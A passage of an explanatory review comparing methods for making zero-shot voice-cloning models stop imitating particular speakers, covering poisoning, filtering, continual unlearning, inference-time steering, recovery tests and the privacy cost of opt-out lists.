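| 100 | EGP | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 100 | EGP with triplet loss | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

With one person to forget, the triplet loss worked better than the perfect filter but damaged the speech, raising the word error rate for that person's clips from 2.72% to 7.86%. With 15 people, poisoning still reduced the similarity to about the level this encoder gives for two different people. With 100, the gap between forgotten and retained people almost disappeared.

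An earlier version of the same paper, *targeted speaker poisoning framework in zero shot text to speech* (Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2026), reported "strong privacy" for up to 15 speakers. The revised version limits this claim to how much the output sounds like the person in the clip.

### Were training speakers harder to suppress?

The researchers expected people from the training data to be harder to suppress than strangers, because the model learned their voices directly. They repeated the tests with one and 15 people from outside the training data, and the AUC was higher for strangers with every poisoning method:

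| Method | 1 training speaker | 1 stranger | 15 training speakers | 15 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Adapted TGU | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Adapted TGU with triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| EGP | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The single-person test is weak evidence because it compares one training speaker with one stranger. Even the unaltered model imitated that stranger a little worse than the other people. The 15-person test is better evidence. The unaltered model and the perfect filter both had a lower AUC for the strangers there, so the choice of people doesn't explain why poisoning worked better on them.

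The size of the effect is uncertain. It was 0.10 and 0.11 for the two adapted TGU versions but only 0.01 for EGP. With the triplet loss, EGP's speech for the 15 strangers had a word error rate of 18.17%, so some of the lower similarity may come from broken speech. The test used one draw of 15 people from each group, one model and one encoder. If the effect is real, the model retains extra information about its training speakers, even though earlier tests found little sign of it when the model imitated them.

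### Drifting toward another forgotten person

Poisoning can make the output sound less like the person in the clip and more like another forgotten person. Max-FSSIM (maximum forget-set similarity) is meant to detect this. For each output, it takes the highest similarity to any forgotten person other than the one in the clip, then averages these values over all outputs.

The triplet loss could cause such drift. If three forgotten voices lie in a row, pushing an output away from the first moves it toward the second, and pushing it away from the second moves it toward the first or the third. Forgetting more voices leaves less space between them. The retained voice that the model learns to use instead might also resemble a forgotten one.

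With 15 training speakers, Max-FSSIM was 0.91 for all the methods, and also for the unaltered model and the perfect filter, because almost any voice has a close match by chance in a group of this size. The test therefore can't show whether poisoning caused any drift, although Lertpetchpun's team concluded that worst-case leakage remains unsolved when there are several people to forget. A useful version would subtract the perfect filter's score and use an encoder that separates different people more clearly.

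### Filtering the reference clips

A filter can check each reference clip before it reaches the model, which stays unchanged. A perfect filter had an AUC of about 0.9 for every size of the list of people to forget, and it didn't damage the speech. The real filter that Lertpetchpun's team tried failed. It compared each clip with every recording of the people on the list and replaced the clip if any similarity exceeded 0.86. With just one person on the list, the average similarity for retained people fell from 0.87 to 0.63, so the filter must have replaced nearly everyone's clips.

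The rule probably failed because it makes so many comparisons. If each unrelated recording had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, comparing a clip with 200 recordings would flag 87% of innocent users. Comparing the clip with one average embedding per person, at a properly calibrated threshold, would make fewer mistakes. But false matches would still add up as the list of people grew, as they do in a search for a training speaker.

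A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep improving its filter, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed the model's parameters for this reason, although they didn't test whether someone with the weights could undo the change.

### Requests that arrive one at a time

Kim's TGU experiment removed ten people at once, but a company would receive requests over months or years. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applied TGU to one person after another. The first person's voice came back as soon as they removed the second:

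| Method | First person, after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Other people, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.649 |
| TGU | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| SGU | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

Each round of TGU includes ordinary training on other people's voices, which maintains the model's general ability to imitate. Nothing in the second round trains the model to keep failing to imitate the first person. The company could include the first person's recordings in every later round, but then it would have to keep the voice data that the person asked it to delete. The paper calls this the data retention paradox.

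CORTIS, the method it proposes, adds two restrictions to TGU. First, it scores each parameter by how much it matters for forgetting the person now being removed, relative to how much it matters for imitating others and forgetting people removed earlier. It updates only the top 30%. Second, it removes from each update any movement along the directions used in earlier removals. If an earlier removal changed two parameters in the direction (1, 0) and the new update is (2, 5), CORTIS applies (0, 5).

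After five removal requests, all five people had similarity scores below 0.2. Similarity for other people had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527, still above the 0.46 that the researchers treat as failure. The third request took 3.5 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 87.5 hours for rerunning TGU on all three people. Five requests is few for a public service, and the researchers didn't test whether someone could deliberately recover the voices.

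CORTIS discards the recordings but keeps the parameter scores and update directions it computed from each person's voice, a point its paper does not emphasize. The paper rejects a rival method partly because that method stores a separate model for each person, from which someone could recover a direction specific to that speaker. The same objection might apply to CORTIS's records, so it would be worth checking whether they reveal anything about the voice.

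### Suppression without retraining

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, changed a model's behavior while it runs and left its parameters alone. Their method, TruS, needs one clip of the person and works on F5-TTS:

1. Run the model on clips of 30 other people and average its internal activations at each layer and step of generation.
2. Do the same with the person's clip and subtract the average. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction S that represents what is distinctive about this person.
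3. When a user supplies the person's clip, change the activations x in the layers and steps where the person differs most from the average:

new x = x − 1.2 × (x · S) × S

For example, if S is (1, 0) and x is (0.5, 2), the new x is (−0.1, 2).

Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers from the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. In a separate test, emotion was almost unchanged. The encoder differs from the one in the VoiceBox experiments, and without a calibrated threshold it is hard to tell whether 0.477 still counts as the same person. It would count as a match under the ECAPA-TDNN threshold of 0.25 mentioned in the first section, but not under the threshold of 0.6.

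Lee's team also ran the older methods on F5-TTS. TGU took 430 hours on two graphics processors and reduced similarity to the removed speaker only to 0.510. SGU reduced it to 0.106 but also lowered the similarity score for other people from 0.678 to 0.290. TGU's success on VoiceBox may therefore not carry over to other models, though a flaw in the new implementation could also explain the weak result.

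TruS scores perfectly for everyone else because the researchers switch it on only for people who have opted out. In practice, the service would have to recognize those people from their clips, and Lertpetchpun's filter failed at this step. A service that could recognize them reliably could refuse the request instead. TruS also offers no protection once the weights are public, since anyone can run the model without it.

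### What would show that a person has been removed?

Showing that a person's recordings no longer influence a model requires comparing it with one retrained without them, as Ok's team did. A membership test could check this from outside, but none of the voice-cloning studies ran one. TGU might even leave more influence behind, because it trains the model further on the person's recordings.

A speaker who wants the model to stop imitating them needs tests on new clips of their voice, with the output checked by more than one speaker encoder and by human listeners. The testers should also try to get around the removal, for example by raising the pitch of a clip, having the model imitate the altered voice and lowering the pitch of the output.

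Recovery tests matter if the weights are public, because an attacker could retrain the model to restore a removed voice. In 2025, Kim's team retrained their TGU model on about 15 minutes of speech from each forgotten person, and similarity to those people's voices rose to 0.735, above the original 0.708. The model lost much of its ability to imitate anyone else, scoring 0.303. The team regards this as building a new model of those people, which an attacker could do with any text-to-speech system. With one minute of speech per person, similarity stayed at 0.162. But an attacker may not need any recordings of the person, because similarity to the first voice removed with TGU returned to 0.612 after training that didn't include that person.

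Image classifiers can also recover what they were meant to forget. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that further training on only the retained images could raise accuracy on "forgotten" images from about 50% to nearly 100%. This didn't happen in a model retrained without the forgotten images, so the recovery is a sign that the classifier still held the information. The same test is ambiguous for a zero-shot voice model, which can imitate a person even if it was never trained on their recordings. If the voice returns, the block has failed, but the model may not have retained any of the person's data.

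### The cost of handing over a voice

All of these methods need recordings of the person they are supposed to protect. TGU used about 15 minutes of speech per person for the removal, while TruS needs one clip and keeps speaker embeddings of everyone who has opted out. The method in *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), which makes a speech recognizer leave chosen people's words out of its transcripts, also needs a short voice sample of each of them.

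For a training speaker, this might be acceptable, because the company already has the recordings and can delete them after one removal. Someone the company never recorded would have to give it biometric data to ask for protection. A stored list of embeddings would also help a thief recognize those people in other recordings.

Selective failure can reveal who is on the list of removed speakers even if nobody steals it. If a model imitates nearly everyone well but produces random voices when given one person's clips, that person has probably asked for removal. Anyone with a three-second clip of a particular politician or abuse victim could check whether that person had asked.

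Asking for consent before cloning avoids most of this, because only people who want a clone need to provide a voice sample. The Turkish voice-cloning system *Alania-2* (2026) does this for its "professional" clones, which require a live reading from the speaker. The system compares the reading with the uploaded voice without storing the embeddings. Its instant clones rely only on the user's statement that the speaker has agreed. The developers also keep the weights private. If the weights were public, a user could skip the consent check as easily as a filter.
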